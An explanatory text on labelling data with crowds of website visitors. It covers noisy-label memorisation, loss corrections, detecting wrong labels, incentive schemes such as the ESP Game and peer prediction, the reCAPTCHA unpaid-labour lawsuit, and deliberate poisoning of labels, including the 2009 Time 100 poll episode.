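Chew and colleagues describe the error in a single answer as a sum of three parts:

error = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here βⱼ comes from item j, ρᵢ from the habits of person i, and σᵢⱼₜ from that person's momentary state. Averaging many people's answers largely removes ρᵢ and σᵢⱼₜ, but βⱼ is the same in every answer to that item, so the average still contains all of it.

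Trams also look alike, so a model can learn "things on rails with overhead wires are buses" as easily as it learns a true rule. If visitors from the same site label the test photographs, the operator may not notice, because the model is scored as correct when it calls a tram a bus. Having experts label the test photographs would expose the mistake.

### How networks memorise wrong labels

Large neural networks have enough parameters to fit individual training items, including those with wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, followed this process in a fairly small network with about 670,000 parameters. They trained it on 60,000 images of handwritten digits after replacing some labels with random wrong ones.

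| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of the best accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 20.0% |

When 40 per cent of the labels were wrong, the network gave the true digit for 96 per cent of the mislabelled training images at epoch 5. It had memorised half of the wrong labels by about epoch 20 and 98 per cent of them by the end of training. By then it also misclassified about a third of the new images.

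The way training works helps explain why the network learns correct labels before it fits wrong ones. Thousands of correctly labelled sevens push the parameters in similar directions, while randomly mislabelled ones push in scattered directions that mostly cancel. Once the network reads most sevens correctly, their penalties become small. The large penalties that remain come mainly from wrong labels, and further training reduces them by fitting the mislabelled images individually.

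The simplest remedy is to stop training early, when accuracy on a held-back set of items with trusted labels starts to fall. Waiting until the training loss levels off is much riskier. In this experiment, the two baselines were stopping at that point and training to the end, and both gave accuracy between 12 and 66 percentage points below that of the best epoch.

Early stopping relies on the network learning the true pattern before it memorises wrong labels, which does not always happen. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes arithmetic tasks on which models memorised wrong labels faster than right ones, and test accuracy improved substantially only long after the models had fitted the whole training set. Stopping early on these tasks would have ended training after the models had memorised wrong labels but before that improvement.

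Models also memorise mistakes made by people. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned pretrained image models on human labels for ten kinds of object. After 40 epochs the models reproduced 99 to 100 per cent of the wrong labels. One model's test accuracy was 72.1 per cent when about 40 per cent of the labels were wrong, compared with 98.4 per cent when it was trained on correct labels.

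### Correcting the loss with estimated error rates

If the operator knows how often visitors make each kind of mistake, the training penalty can allow for it. In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proposed a corrected penalty for class-dependent noise. Writing L(yes) and L(no) for the ordinary penalties when the label is "yes" and "no", it is:

penalty for a "yes" label = [(1 − f) · L(yes) − m · L(no)] / (1 − m − f)

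penalty for a "no" label = [(1 − m) · L(no) − f · L(yes)] / (1 − m − f)

With 30 per cent misses and no false alarms, a "yes" label costs [L(yes) − 0.3 · L(no)] / 0.7 and a "no" label costs L(no). A photograph of a bus gets a "yes" 70 per cent of the time and a "no" 30 per cent of the time, so its average penalty is:

0.7 · [L(yes) − 0.3 · L(no)] / 0.7 + 0.3 · L(no) = L(yes)

This equals the penalty a correct label would have produced. The method becomes unstable when visitors' answers are little better than chance. If both error rates are 45 per cent, the penalty for a "yes" label is 5.5 · L(yes) − 4.5 · L(no), and a few unlucky labels can change the result substantially.

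Natarajan and colleagues also found a simpler correction, which weights the two labels differently. In the example, a "yes" label gets a weight of 0.65 and a "no" label 0.35. The operator could get the same effect by training as usual and lowering the model's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.35, since 0.7 · η is above 0.35 exactly when η is above 0.5.

Another method, forward correction, changes the model's prediction before comparing it with the label. Suppose the model gives a photograph a 90 per cent chance of containing a bus, and visitors miss 30 per cent of buses. The chance of a "yes" label is then 63 per cent. If a visitor answers "no", the penalty is −ln 0.37 = 0.99 instead of −ln 0.10 = 2.30, so the mistake changes the model less.

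Forward correction has had modest results on real answers. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) tested it on crowd labels for language tasks. On detecting offensive statements, three models scored an average of 81.2 with the correction and 81.5 without it. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, they averaged 58.8 with it and 58.7 without. Researchers are still refining the method, for example in *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (2026). But a correction with one error rate per class cannot repair mistakes that depend on the item, because it would treat a clear bus and a half-hidden one as equally likely to have been missed.

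### Finding suspect labels

The operator can instead look for individual labels that are probably wrong. Comparing each label with the model's own prediction fails once the model has memorised the labels. In the tests by Li and colleagues on ten-class images, at most 1.9 per cent of predictions differed from the label, even when 58 per cent of the labels were wrong.

Confident learning avoids this problem by using predictions from models that were not trained on the label being checked. The operator splits the data into, say, four parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other three. For each class, the operator then takes the items with that label and averages the probability the models assign to the class. Suppose photographs labelled "bus" get an average bus probability of 0.8. A photograph labelled "no bus" with a bus probability of 0.93 is above that average, so its label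 is suspect. Counting such cases for each pair of classes also gives an estimate of how often people confuse the two.

Li and colleagues compared confident learning with their own method, which needs only the finished model. For each image, they calculate how a training update would spread changes across the model's parameters. Memorising a wrong label makes the update smaller but does not erase the pattern of changes. They then relabel the image as the other class whose average pattern is most similar to its own. If the pattern fits better under the new label, they flag the original label.

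Across 11 noisy datasets, 94 per cent of the labels the new method flagged were wrong, compared with 85 per cent for confident learning, but confident learning came closer to the true number of wrong labels. After the flagged examples were removed and the models retrained, average accuracy was almost the same for both methods, at 90.2 per cent with the new method and 90.3 per cent with confident learning. The new method took 14 seconds to check 5,000 images, while confident learning took about 23 minutes because it had to train four more models.

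The table gives the new method's results for one model on ten kinds of object.

| Labels | Share wrong | Accuracy with all labels | Accuracy without suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Combined human answers | 9% | 94.6% | 96.3% |
| Single human answers | 17% | 91.0% | 95.6% |
| Worst human answers | 40% | 72.1% | 89.1% |
| Random errors | 20% | 90.6% | 98.1% |

Removing the examples suspected of having wrong labels almost completely repaired the damage from random errors, but not the damage from human ones. People tend to confuse classes that look alike, and those errors are harder to detect. On a dataset with 100 classes, the method found 54 per cent of the wrong labels that belonged to a different group from the correct label, but only 28 per cent of those in the same group, such as one kind of tree labelled as another. It was also much weaker on text. When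 37 per cent of the news articles in a dataset had the wrong topic label, the method flagged at most 1 per cent of the articles when applied to one of the language models.

Confident learning could flag correct labels as errors when most people make the same mistake. If 80 per cent of trams are labelled "bus", a model trained on the dataset's other photographs will confidently predict "bus" for a tram. The method would then flag the minority of trams that are labelled correctly. Removing these automatically would make the dataset worse, so it is safer to have a knowledgeable person check the flagged photographs.

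### Training on the spread of answers

An operator can also keep the disagreement. If four of five visitors say that a photograph contains a bus, the training label can be 0.8 instead of 1. The cross-entropy penalty becomes:

loss = −[0.8 · ln p + 0.2 · ln(1 − p)]

The average penalty is smallest when the model returns p = 0.8, so training no longer pushes the model to be certain about a photograph that viewers disagreed on. Training on each of the five answers separately gives the same average penalty, so the operator does not need a consensus step.

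*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) compared ways of training on labels from simulated workers, a fifth of whom were always right while the rest guessed. Models trained on vote shares did significantly better than models trained on the majority label. Weighting the votes by each worker's estimated reliability also worked better than first reducing them to one label.

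Vote shares are rough when there are few votes. Three answers can produce only 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, and a 67 may mean an ambiguous photograph or one careless visitor. Vote shares also preserve shared mistakes, so the trams get a label of about 0.8 for "bus". Whether the spread is worth learning depends on the question, and Chew and colleagues offer a statistical test of whether a task behaves as if it had one true answer for everybody or a different one for each person. Combining the votes makes sense if there is one true answer, but if people's answers really differ, a consensus label would lose information that a model of the spread keeps.

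### More items or more answers

An operator who can collect only a fixed number of answers has to choose between labelling many items once and fewer items several times. If visitors are right 80 per cent of the time and the site can collect 3,000 answers, asking once per item yields 2,400 right labels and 600 wrong ones. Asking three times and taking the majority yields about 896 right and 104 wrong. The second set has a lower error rate, but a model may learn more from the first, because it contains far more variety and the random errors partly cancel out during training.

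Khetan and colleagues derived a rule for yes-or-no questions on which everyone is equally accurate. For a fixed total number of answers, their upper limit on the model's excess error is proportional to:

√r / (1 − 2β)

Here r is the number of answers per item, and β is the average probability assigned to the wrong label after seeing the answers. If people are right 90 per cent of the time, β is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for a single answer, and the denominator is 0.64. Going from one answer to three raises √r by 73 per cent but the denominator by at most 56 per cent, from 0.64 to 1, so three answers are worse than one. By this rule, one answer per item is best whenever people are at least 82.5 per cent accurate.

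Chen and colleagues compared the two plans using real crowd labels, with 12,000 answers each. They also tried a compromise in which they labelled 10,000 items once, trained a model, and collected two more answers for each of the 1,000 items with the largest penalties. The scores are averages over three models.

| Use of 12,000 answers | Offensive statements | Does one sentence follow from another? |
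|---|---|---|
| 12,000 items, one answer each | 81.5 | 58.7 |
| 4,000 items, three answers each | 80.4 | 56.9 |
| 10,000 items once, 1,000 of them twice more | 81.6 | 59.1 |

One answer per item beat three on every task and with every model. Relabelling items with suspect labels helped slightly. More recently, *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also found that spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items. This held at all 15 budget levels tested, and the difference was statistically significant at 14 of them. On one dataset, the first additional answer to an item improved predictions by 0.58 on a logarithmic scale and the second by only 0.22.

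Collecting several answers per item can still work better when respondents are poor. With the simulated crowd of mostly guessers, the reliability-weighted method improved as answers per image rose from one to five, even though the number of images fell. Khetan and colleagues got better results from single answers by judging each worker against the model's predictions, but each of their 100 workers supplied about 500 labels. A website cannot judge a visitor this way from one answer. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), where a model chose which texts to label next, asking several people about the same text also tended to work better than relying on the person who seemed best.

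Collecting several labels per item also makes sense when items are scarce or when each label matters in its own right. reCAPTCHA, for example, had to get every word of a book right. Test labels must be accurate too, because a wrong one distorts the measurement of every model tested with it.

### Webcam pictures of Mount Fuji

In November 2026, Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, studied gamified labels and a model trained on them. They asked 22 people to judge how visible Mount Fuji was in pictures from webcams around it. The choices were Perfect, Clear, Cloudy, Obscured and Bad, the last for unusable pictures. In some sessions, a shared display showed a leaderboard and the group's progress along a mountain path. The labellers were mostly students paid by the hour, so their answers are not incidental labels, but a website could easily ask its visitors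 for the same judgement.

About one picture in ten came from a reference set that one of the researchers had labelled earlier. Leaving out votes for Bad, which the reference set did not use, the labellers chose the same class as the researcher 49.1 per cent of the time and were within one class 95.4 per cent of the time. When the researcher had chosen Cloudy, 59 per cent of the votes were for the neighbouring class, Obscured, and only 21 per cent for Cloudy. When the researcher had chosen Perfect, 31 per cent were for Clear. Agreement was similar with and without the game.

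The reference labels were unstable too. When the researcher relabelled 232 pictures after three months, 54 per cent of the labels changed. Some of those changes may involve pictures newly judged unusable, since only 161 of the 232 received a visibility class both times. But even if all the other labels changed, about a third of those 161 must have changed too. The 49.1 per cent therefore measures agreement with one person's changing judgements, and is a poor guide to how often the labellers were wrong.

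Bible and colleagues trained image models on up to 14,049 crowd-labelled pictures, 96 per cent of which had a single vote. They tested each model on 3,720 other pictures.

| Labels used | Share of the pool | Exact class correct |
|---|---|---|
| 703 | 5% | 61.2% |
| 1,405 | 10% | 65.0% |
| 3,513 | 25% | 68.2% |
| 7,025 | 50% | 70.2% |
| 14,049 | 100% | 71.0% |

Training on a quarter of the labels lowered accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points and cut labelling time from 55 hours to roughly 14. The last doubling of the data raised accuracy by less than one point. Single votes were evidently good enough to train a useful model, since always choosing the most common class would have scored 40.8 per cent.

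But the test labels were also single crowd votes. A model that had learned to label cloudy views Obscured would be marked correct whenever a labeller had made the same mistake, so the scores don't measure how much harm shared mistakes did. Noise in the test labels also limits how high any model can score, which may partly explain why the curve flattens.

When Bible and colleagues merged Perfect and Clear into Good, and Cloudy and Obscured into Poor, agreement with the reference rose to 90.2 per cent. The researcher's own repeated labels matched 89 per cent of the time on the 161 pictures, and the model trained on the full pool scored 89.7 per cent. Some of the rise occurred because two classes produce more agreement by chance than four. Merging also removed the boundary between Cloudy and Obscured, where the labellers disagreed most with the reference. A traveller deciding whether to set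 out may not need that distinction.

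## Why people answer, and when honest effort pays

Visitors who see a labelling prompt on a website are usually unpaid, unlike the students who judged the pictures of Mount Fuji. The fourth assumption, that respondents have a reason to try, therefore depends on what else they get from answering. They may want to open a page, win a game, help a project or improve a service they use. A correct label doesn't automatically bring any of these rewards, because the operator usually doesn't know the correct label when the visitor answers.

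### What visitors get for an answer

| Motive | What brings the reward | How the answer may differ from a careful label |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past a gate | An answer that the check accepts | The visitor stops looking once the answer seems good enough to pass |
| Play | Points | The player gives whichever answer scores soonest |
| Helping a project | Useful work | The volunteer picks appealing items and leaves the dull ones |
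| Better service | Results that suit the visitor | The visitor exaggerates, or answers a different question |
| Money | Accepted answers per hour | The worker goes as fast as the checks allow |

A site that requires visitors to label pictures before they can enter collects answers from nearly everyone who wants to get in, including people with no interest in labelling. When part of an object crosses into the next square, visitors have to guess whether marking that square will be counted as correct, and their guess may differ from what they would say if someone asked them about the picture. Many also want the task to be over. *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study*, by Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, reports a survey at a Californian university in which about 40 per cent of participants found picture challenges annoying or very annoying, compared with under 10 per cent for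 the checkbox.

Volunteers' interests are closest to the operator's, since someone who wants a project to succeed gains nothing by answering badly. But it is hard to find enough volunteers. Von Ahn and Dabbish did not expect volunteers to label every image on the web, so they built a game.

The hope of better service motivates visitors only if they think their answer will change something. A viewer who presses "Dissatisfied" under a well-made cookery video may just want fewer cookery videos. If the answer instead helps train a model that serves everybody, one click among millions makes almost no difference to the viewer, who therefore gains little by answering carefully.

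A worker paid the same fee for every answer earns more per hour by glancing than by looking carefully, unless the employer's checks catch the mistakes.

### How the ESP Game turned play into labels

The ESP Game pairs players at random, and they can't communicate or see each other's guesses. Each player types words for the same picture until they have one in common. The pair has two and a half minutes to get through 15 pictures, with points for each match and a large bonus for finishing the set. If a picture is too difficult, the players can agree to pass.

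People enjoyed the game. Over 80 per cent of those who played in the first four months came back on another day, and 33 of them played more than 1,000 games, or over 40 hours each. Each pair of players produced an average of 3.89 labels a minute. von Ahn and Dabbish calculated that 5,000 people playing continuously for 31 days could give one label to each of the 425 million images then in Google's index.

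Two strangers who share only a picture have little else to go on, so they tend to type words that describe it. To test this, von Ahn and Dabbish asked 15 people who had not played the game to describe 20 pictures in six words each. For every picture, their three most common words were among the game's labels. This is good evidence that the labels were relevant, but it also suggests that the game collected the words that come to mind first.

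Suppose a picture shows an Alsatian, and 70 per cent of players type "dog" among their first few words while 10 per cent type "Alsatian". A player who recognises the breed still does better to start with "dog", even though "Alsatian" would be more useful to someone searching for that breed.

Jain and Parkes (2013) proved a general version of this in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*. In their model, each player first chooses low or high effort. With low effort, players think only of common words, and with high effort they think of rarer ones too. They then choose what order to type the words in. Because of the time limit, Jain and Parkes assumed that players want to match as early as possible and don't care which word they match on.

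Under that assumption, if both players choose low effort and type their most common words first, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. The result holds unless all words are equally common. Low effort is the best choice even against a partner who makes a high effort but also types common words first. Jain and Parkes did not account for the trouble of thinking up rare words, which would make low effort still more attractive.

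### Banned words and their limits

The game's designers anticipated part of this problem. Once a pair agrees on a word for a picture, the game adds it to a list of banned words beside the picture, and later pairs may not type it. The ban also covers singulars, plurals and phrases containing the word. The list can show up to six words, so once "dog" and "lead" are banned, players need a more specific word. When pairs keep passing on a picture, the operator retires it. According to *Games with a Purpose* (von Ahn, 2006), a match also earns more points when the picture has more banned words.

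Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic, in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, showed how much guesswork remained in the game. They wrote a program that played without processing the pictures, using only patterns learned from already labelled pictures and any banned words. It agreed with its human partner on 69 per cent of all pictures, and on 81 per cent of those with at least one banned word.

The list helped the program because banned words hint at other labels. If "man" is banned, for example, "guy" is a good guess. Jain and Parkes report from the same research that 81 per cent of the images labelled "guy" also had the label "man", and that colours made up over 10 per cent of the banned words on about 14,500 images. Such labels may be correct, but a label that a program can predict without seeing the picture adds little information beyond the earlier ones. The extra points for pictures with more banned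 words therefore go to some of the pictures on which blind guessing works best.

Weber and colleagues proposed giving more points for less predictable words. Jain and Parkes studied a similar change, in which players care only about the rarity of the word they match on. Typing the rarest words first then becomes an equilibrium, provided both players make the same effort. High effort is also an equilibrium if word frequencies fall off roughly as they do in English and each step towards a rarer word adds the same number of points. But the operator doesn't know in advance which words suit a picture, so Jain and Parkes suggest adjusting the points as more people play. Their proof also leaves out the time limit, and players with 15 pictures to finish would still be tempted to type obvious words such as "dog".

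### Scoring answers that nobody can check

Rewarding agreement, as the ESP Game does, fails for yes-or-no questions because people can agree without looking, by always giving the same answer. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) gives the example of workers hired to find objectionable images. If they all declared every image clean, a rule that paid for agreement would pay them in full.

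Economists and computer scientists have looked for scoring rules under which honest answers earn the most, even when the operator doesn't know the right answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed one called peer prediction. The operator uses one visitor's answer to predict another visitor's answer about the same item, and pays the first visitor according to how accurate the prediction was.

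Suppose half the photographs show a bus and visitors are right 80 per cent of the time. If one visitor says "yes", the chance that another also says "yes" is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the first says "no", it is 0.32. The operator could use this score:

score = 1 − (x − q)²

Here q is the predicted chance of a "yes", and x is 1 if the other visitor says "yes" and 0 otherwise. A visitor who thinks the photograph shows a bus can expect 0.78 for answering "yes" and 0.65 for answering "no", so honesty is the better choice as long as others are honest. But if everybody says "yes" without looking, everybody gets 1 − 0.32² = 0.90, which is more than honest visitors get. The operator must also know in advance how common buses are and how accurate visitors are.

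Bayesian truth serum, which does not need that knowledge, asks each person to give an answer and to predict how other people will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If the typical prediction is that 20 per cent will say "yes" and 30 per cent do, a "yes" scores ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41 and a "no" scores ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13. People who saw a bus tend to expect more "yes" answers than people who didn't, so they expect the rest of the crowd to underestimate how common "yes" will be. This gives them a reason to say what they saw.

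Honesty is the best-paid equilibrium of this method, but this is guaranteed only as the number of people answering each item grows without limit. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that a later version works with small groups but pays the maximum to people who all give the same answer blindly. Peer prediction and truth serum also both assume that people already have an opinion, as customers who have used a product do, and reward them for reporting it honestly. Somebody labelling a photograph, however, has to make the effort to look at it before they have anything to report.

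### Subtracting agreement on unrelated items

Dasgupta and Ghosh wanted to reward the looking as well. Their rule compares two people on an item they both answered, then subtracts the agreement to be expected from how often each says "yes" on other items:

score = A − B

B = a₁ · a₂ + (1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂)

A is 1 if the two people's answers to the shared item match and 0 if they don't. The terms a₁ and a₂ are the shares of "yes" among each person's answers to other items, which must be different for the two people. Cohen's kappa starts with much the same subtraction, but here the result determines a payment.

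The table gives average scores. Honest respondents look at each photograph and are right 80 per cent of the time.

| Pair | Agreement on the shared item (A) | Agreement expected from other items (B) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always say "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One honest, one always says "yes" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both honest, half the photographs show buses | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
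| Both honest, 5% of the photographs show buses | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Two honest people who are each right 80% of the time agree on a shared photograph with probability 0.68 (0.64 that both are right plus 0.04 that both are wrong). On unrelated photographs, each says "yes" half the time, so their answers match with probability 0.5. Their average reward is the difference, 0.18. People who always say "yes" match just as often on unrelated photographs as on shared ones, so they earn nothing.

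In the simplest version, the operator looks at only one other answer from each person, given on an unrelated photograph. The pair scores 1 if their answers match on the shared photograph but differ on the unrelated ones, −1 if they differ on the shared photograph but match on the unrelated ones, and 0 otherwise. An honest pair scores 1 in 34 per cent of cases and −1 in 16 per cent, which again averages 0.18. A single score is therefore a poor guide to whether somebody tried, and the incentive comes from the average over many items.

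Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that it is an equilibrium for everyone to make a full effort and report honestly, and that no other equilibrium pays more. An equilibrium in which everyone looks carefully and then reports the opposite pays the same. In another, everyone guesses and earns nothing. Giving each person some chance of being compared with a reliable respondent who always tries is enough to rule out this last equilibrium, even if the operator doesn't know which respondents are reliable.

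The more effort it takes to examine a photograph, the more a point must be worth. If a respondent values that effort at a penny, the 0.18 points that an honest answer earns must be worth more than a penny, so a point must be worth about 6 pence. When only 5 per cent of the photographs show buses, the figure rises to 29 pence. If only one partner in 20 is reliable and the rest guess, a point must be worth more than £1.11 before anyone else gains by looking, even with equal numbers of bus and non-bus photographs. In the proof, the operator can set the value of a point as high as necessary, but a real operator has a budget.

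### Why the rule does not suit one-time visitors

The proofs depend on several premises, which hold much better for paid workers than for website visitors.

| Premise | Paid worker with many items | Anonymous, unpaid visitor who answers once |
|---|---|---|
| Each person answers several items | Holds | Fails |
| The score is worth more than the effort | Holds if the pay is high enough | Fails |
| People who try are right more than half the time | The employer can test this first | The operator can't test each visitor |
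| Items look equally promising before anyone examines them | Often holds | Often doubtful |
| Partners can't agree on answers in advance | Usually holds | Usually holds |

B cannot be calculated for a visitor who answers only once, because it depends on the visitor's other answers. An operator could still compute a score by comparing the visitor's answer with one stranger's answer to the same photograph and another stranger's answer to a different photograph. Always saying "yes" would still earn zero on average. But a score doesn't matter to a visitor who isn't paid for it and never comes back.

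A gate could in principle supply the missing reward by letting in only visitors with good scores, but control items suit a gate better because the operator can check the answer at once. A score that compares visitors' answers may depend on somebody who has not answered yet, while the visitor wants the page to open now. The operator would also turn away many honest people, since two careful visitors who are each 80 per cent accurate disagree on about a third of photographs.

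The premise about accuracy fails on misleading items even when people try. If 80 per cent of visitors mistake a tram for a bus, two visitors agree 68 per cent of the time, as often as they would if 80 per cent had answered correctly. The rule then rewards them for making the same mistake. The premise that items are equally promising can also fail, because a visitor may notice at a glance that a photograph is blurred and save the effort for a clearer one.

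### The complaint about unpaid work

Gate prompts also raise the question of whether an operator may fairly ask for the work at all, since a visitor to a login page can't decline without losing access to the page. Critics of reCAPTCHA say Google used a security check to take useful work from people without paying them and often without their knowledge. Google's 2026 terms restrict what it may do with new data, so the complaint is mainly about earlier years.

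In 2025, Searles and colleagues tried to estimate the wage value of the time people spend solving reCAPTCHAs. They took the volume, about 100 million a day, from a 2010 reCAPTCHA help page and assumed it had not changed since. They multiplied it by average solving times and a minimum wage of $7.50 an hour.

| | Distorted text, 5 years | Checkbox and pictures, 9 years |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 183 billion | 329 billion |
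| Average time | 9.8 seconds | 3.53 seconds |
| Total time | 497 million hours | 322 million hours |
| Value at $7.50 an hour | $3.7 billion | $2.4 billion |

These add up to 819 million hours and $6.1 billion. To value the labels, Searles and colleagues counted about 250 billion sessions, made up of every text session and the fifth of later sessions that they assumed included pictures. At $35 to $129 per 1,000 labelled items, the labels would be worth $8.75 billion to $32.3 billion each time Google sold them. They warn that they have no training in economics and that an economist might call the analysis "amateurish".

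The daily volume is the weakest part of the time estimate, because the researchers apply a single figure from 2010, 100 million a day, to all 14 years. They also describe it in one place as the number of daily users and in another as the number of challenges solved. If the true average was 50 million or 200 million, all the totals would halve or double. The researchers consider 100 million conservative, which is plausible given how much the web has grown, but they had no later count to check it against, and Google refused them access to its data.

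The solving times for the newer version came from 3,625 people, mostly students, who were probably quicker than the average visitor. An earlier study of Mechanical Turk workers found averages of 3.1 to 4.9 seconds for the checkbox and 14 to 26 seconds for pictures. Those times would raise the estimate from 322 million hours to roughly 480 to 830 million. Correcting the wage to the actual US federal minimum of $7.25 makes less difference, lowering the total to $5.9 billion.

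A larger problem is that most of this time was not spent on labelling. Of the 322 million hours, about 135 million went on ticking a box, which labels no picture. In a trial of the text version by reCAPTCHA's inventors, the second word added no measurable delay, so visitors would have spent about as long on an ordinary security check. The 819 million hours are therefore a rough estimate of the time users spent on the whole check.

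The number of labels is also doubtful. In reCAPTCHA's first year, it took 2.7 challenges to produce one deciphered word. At that rate, the 183 billion text sessions would have yielded about 67 billion words, which would cut that part of the valuation by nearly two-thirds. A picture grid might produce several labels at once, but several people would have to confirm each one, and Google has not published how many.

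The price is even harder to defend. It comes from Google's price list for a service that labelled customers' own data to order. Those customers chose the labels and needed the pictures, and the price had to cover the labellers' pay. That does not mean anyone would have paid the same rate for 250 billion answers about house numbers and crossings. Searles and colleagues state that Google sells labelled image data, but they cite the same price list, which does not show that Google ever sold a reCAPTCHA label. A better measure would be what Google would otherwise have paid for the labels it used, but nobody outside the company has the figures to work that out.

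### Rojas-Lozano v. Google

A US court considered the complaint about unpaid work in 2016. Gabriela Rojas-Lozano had typed two words into a reCAPTCHA when she opened a Gmail account in August 2014. She sued Google on behalf of herself and other users, arguing that it had obtained free labour by deceiving them. She said Google had presented the prompt as a security measure and concealed that it profited from the second word, which had no security purpose.

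Jacqueline Scott Corley, a magistrate judge in California, dismissed the case before trial. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Corley (2016), in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc*, found that they would not, mainly because the concealment had not changed what Rojas-Lozano did and had caused her no loss.

The consumer law requires a company to disclose a fact only if a reasonable consumer would think it important. Rojas-Lozano never claimed that she would have refused to type the word if she had known its purpose, and her lawyer admitted at the hearing that he had not asked her whether she would have. Judge Corley thought it defied common sense that anyone would give up a free email account for that reason.

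On loss, Corley wrote that "Google's profit is not Plaintiff's damage". She found nothing to suggest that a reasonable consumer would expect payment for the few seconds it takes to type a word. The wage laws that Rojas-Lozano relied on protect employees, and Rojas-Lozano had never worked for Google. Corley also rejected the argument that the practice was unfair, because users received a free Gmail account and their transcriptions improved Google Maps and Google Books, which were also free. She did not allow Rojas-Lozano to amend the claim.

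Defenders of gate prompts also argue that users benefit, since they give a few seconds of their time instead of money and get a service in return, with some protection from the programs that would otherwise flood it. This reasonably describes someone opening a Gmail account. It fits less well when reCAPTCHA guards another company's site, where the visitor may already be paying for a concert ticket and Google gets the label. Google protects the site in return, which may also benefit visitors, but they have not chosen the arrangement.

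Corley also considered loss one person at a time. A few seconds are trivial to each user, but critics point out that Google collected them from millions of people. Corley ruled only that this plaintiff had no legal claim under the laws she relied on. The order does not settle whether a company that gains from so many small contributions owes the public anything.

The exchange that Corley described also has a practical weakness. Getting the Gmail account depended on correctly typing the word Google already knew, so a user who could tell the two words apart had no selfish reason to read the other one carefully or type it honestly.

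## Deliberately false answers

Some visitors type a false answer on purpose, even when they could get away with a careless one. Poisoning means giving deliberately false answers in order to change a dataset or the model trained on it. Unlike careless visitors, poisoners share an aim, so their false answers agree with one another. They also pay attention, so they pass the operator's checks.

Visitors who give the same false answer do more damage than visitors who make scattered mistakes. When five honest visitors answer each yes-or-no question and each is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. If a fifth of all visitors guess at random instead, the majority is right 89 per cent of the time. If that fifth always give the wrong answer, the figure falls to 75 per cent.

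Someone who deliberately calls every tram a bus but labels everything else correctly will pass any control item that doesn't show a tram. A rule that gives more weight to people with good records will then count this person's false answers about trams more heavily than an average visitor's honest ones.

*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) describes an experiment that added artificial workers to real datasets until they supplied half of all the labels. When these workers answered at random, majority vote became less accurate, but Dawid–Skene and GLAD remained accurate because they estimate each worker's ability. In another condition, the added workers colluded by all giving an item the same randomly chosen label. Estimating ability from agreement is a weaker defence against collusion because colluders always agree with one another.

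### The infeasibility argument

reCAPTCHA took control words from visitors' own answers, and von Ahn and colleagues judged it infeasible to corrupt them. A note to their 2008 paper gives these reasons:

1. An unknown word becomes a control word only if the first three visitors give the same answer.
2. Each of those visitors must also have typed a different control word correctly.
3. The attacker guesses the control words at random.
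4. There are more than 100,000 control words, so the chance of guessing three correctly is about 1 in 10¹⁵, or one in a million billion.

The third step is flawed because it assumes that attackers guess at random, as a program that can't read distorted words would. Human visitors passed 96.1 per cent of the time, so three in a row would all pass with probability 0.961³ = 0.89. The control words therefore give almost no protection against human attackers.

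The remaining protection comes from the first step, because three attackers have to be the first three people to see the same word. The note doesn't calculate the chance of this, which depends on how many honest answers are submitted alongside the false ones.

### The Time 100 campaign

In April 2009, members of Anonymous, a loose online collective, attempted the attack while trying to rig *Time* magazine's online poll for the world's most influential person. Music Machinery's *Inside the precision hack* (2009) reported that they had arranged the top 21 names so that the first letters spelled a message. Their programs had cast tens of millions of votes by the time *Time* added reCAPTCHA. The programs stopped working at once, and the message soon became scrambled.

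According to the blog's follow-up, *moot wins, Time Inc. loses*, the group next tried to write software that could read the distorted words, but gave up after a few days. Then they noticed that reCAPTCHA had the correct answer for only one of the two words it displayed. Participants correctly typed the word that looked easier and entered one agreed obscene word for the other. They hoped that reCAPTCHA would eventually accept the obscene word as the right answer for many images, so that their programs could get through by entering it every time.

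This didn't get the programs working again, so the group voted by hand. They calculated that they needed 191,209 votes. A core team of about a dozen did most of the work, some of them for more than 40 hours, and at their peak they cast about 200 votes a minute. To save time, they drew up rules for recognising the unknown word by its appearance and often typed only the known one. Showing the words in random order did not fully hide which was which. The message was intact when *Time* published the results on 27 April.

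In a reply to Music Machinery about the agreed word, von Ahn wrote that reCAPTCHA served over 400 million challenges a week and showed each unknown word to several random users. He said that about 200,000 false entries didn't "even come close to poisoning our database", and that the group would have needed at least 100 times as many to have any effect. Ben Maurer, reCAPTCHA's chief engineer, added that filters detected people who always typed offensive answers. When a reader objected that "cabbage" would have worked just as well as an obscenity, Maurer answered that the filter for offensive answers was only one of several.

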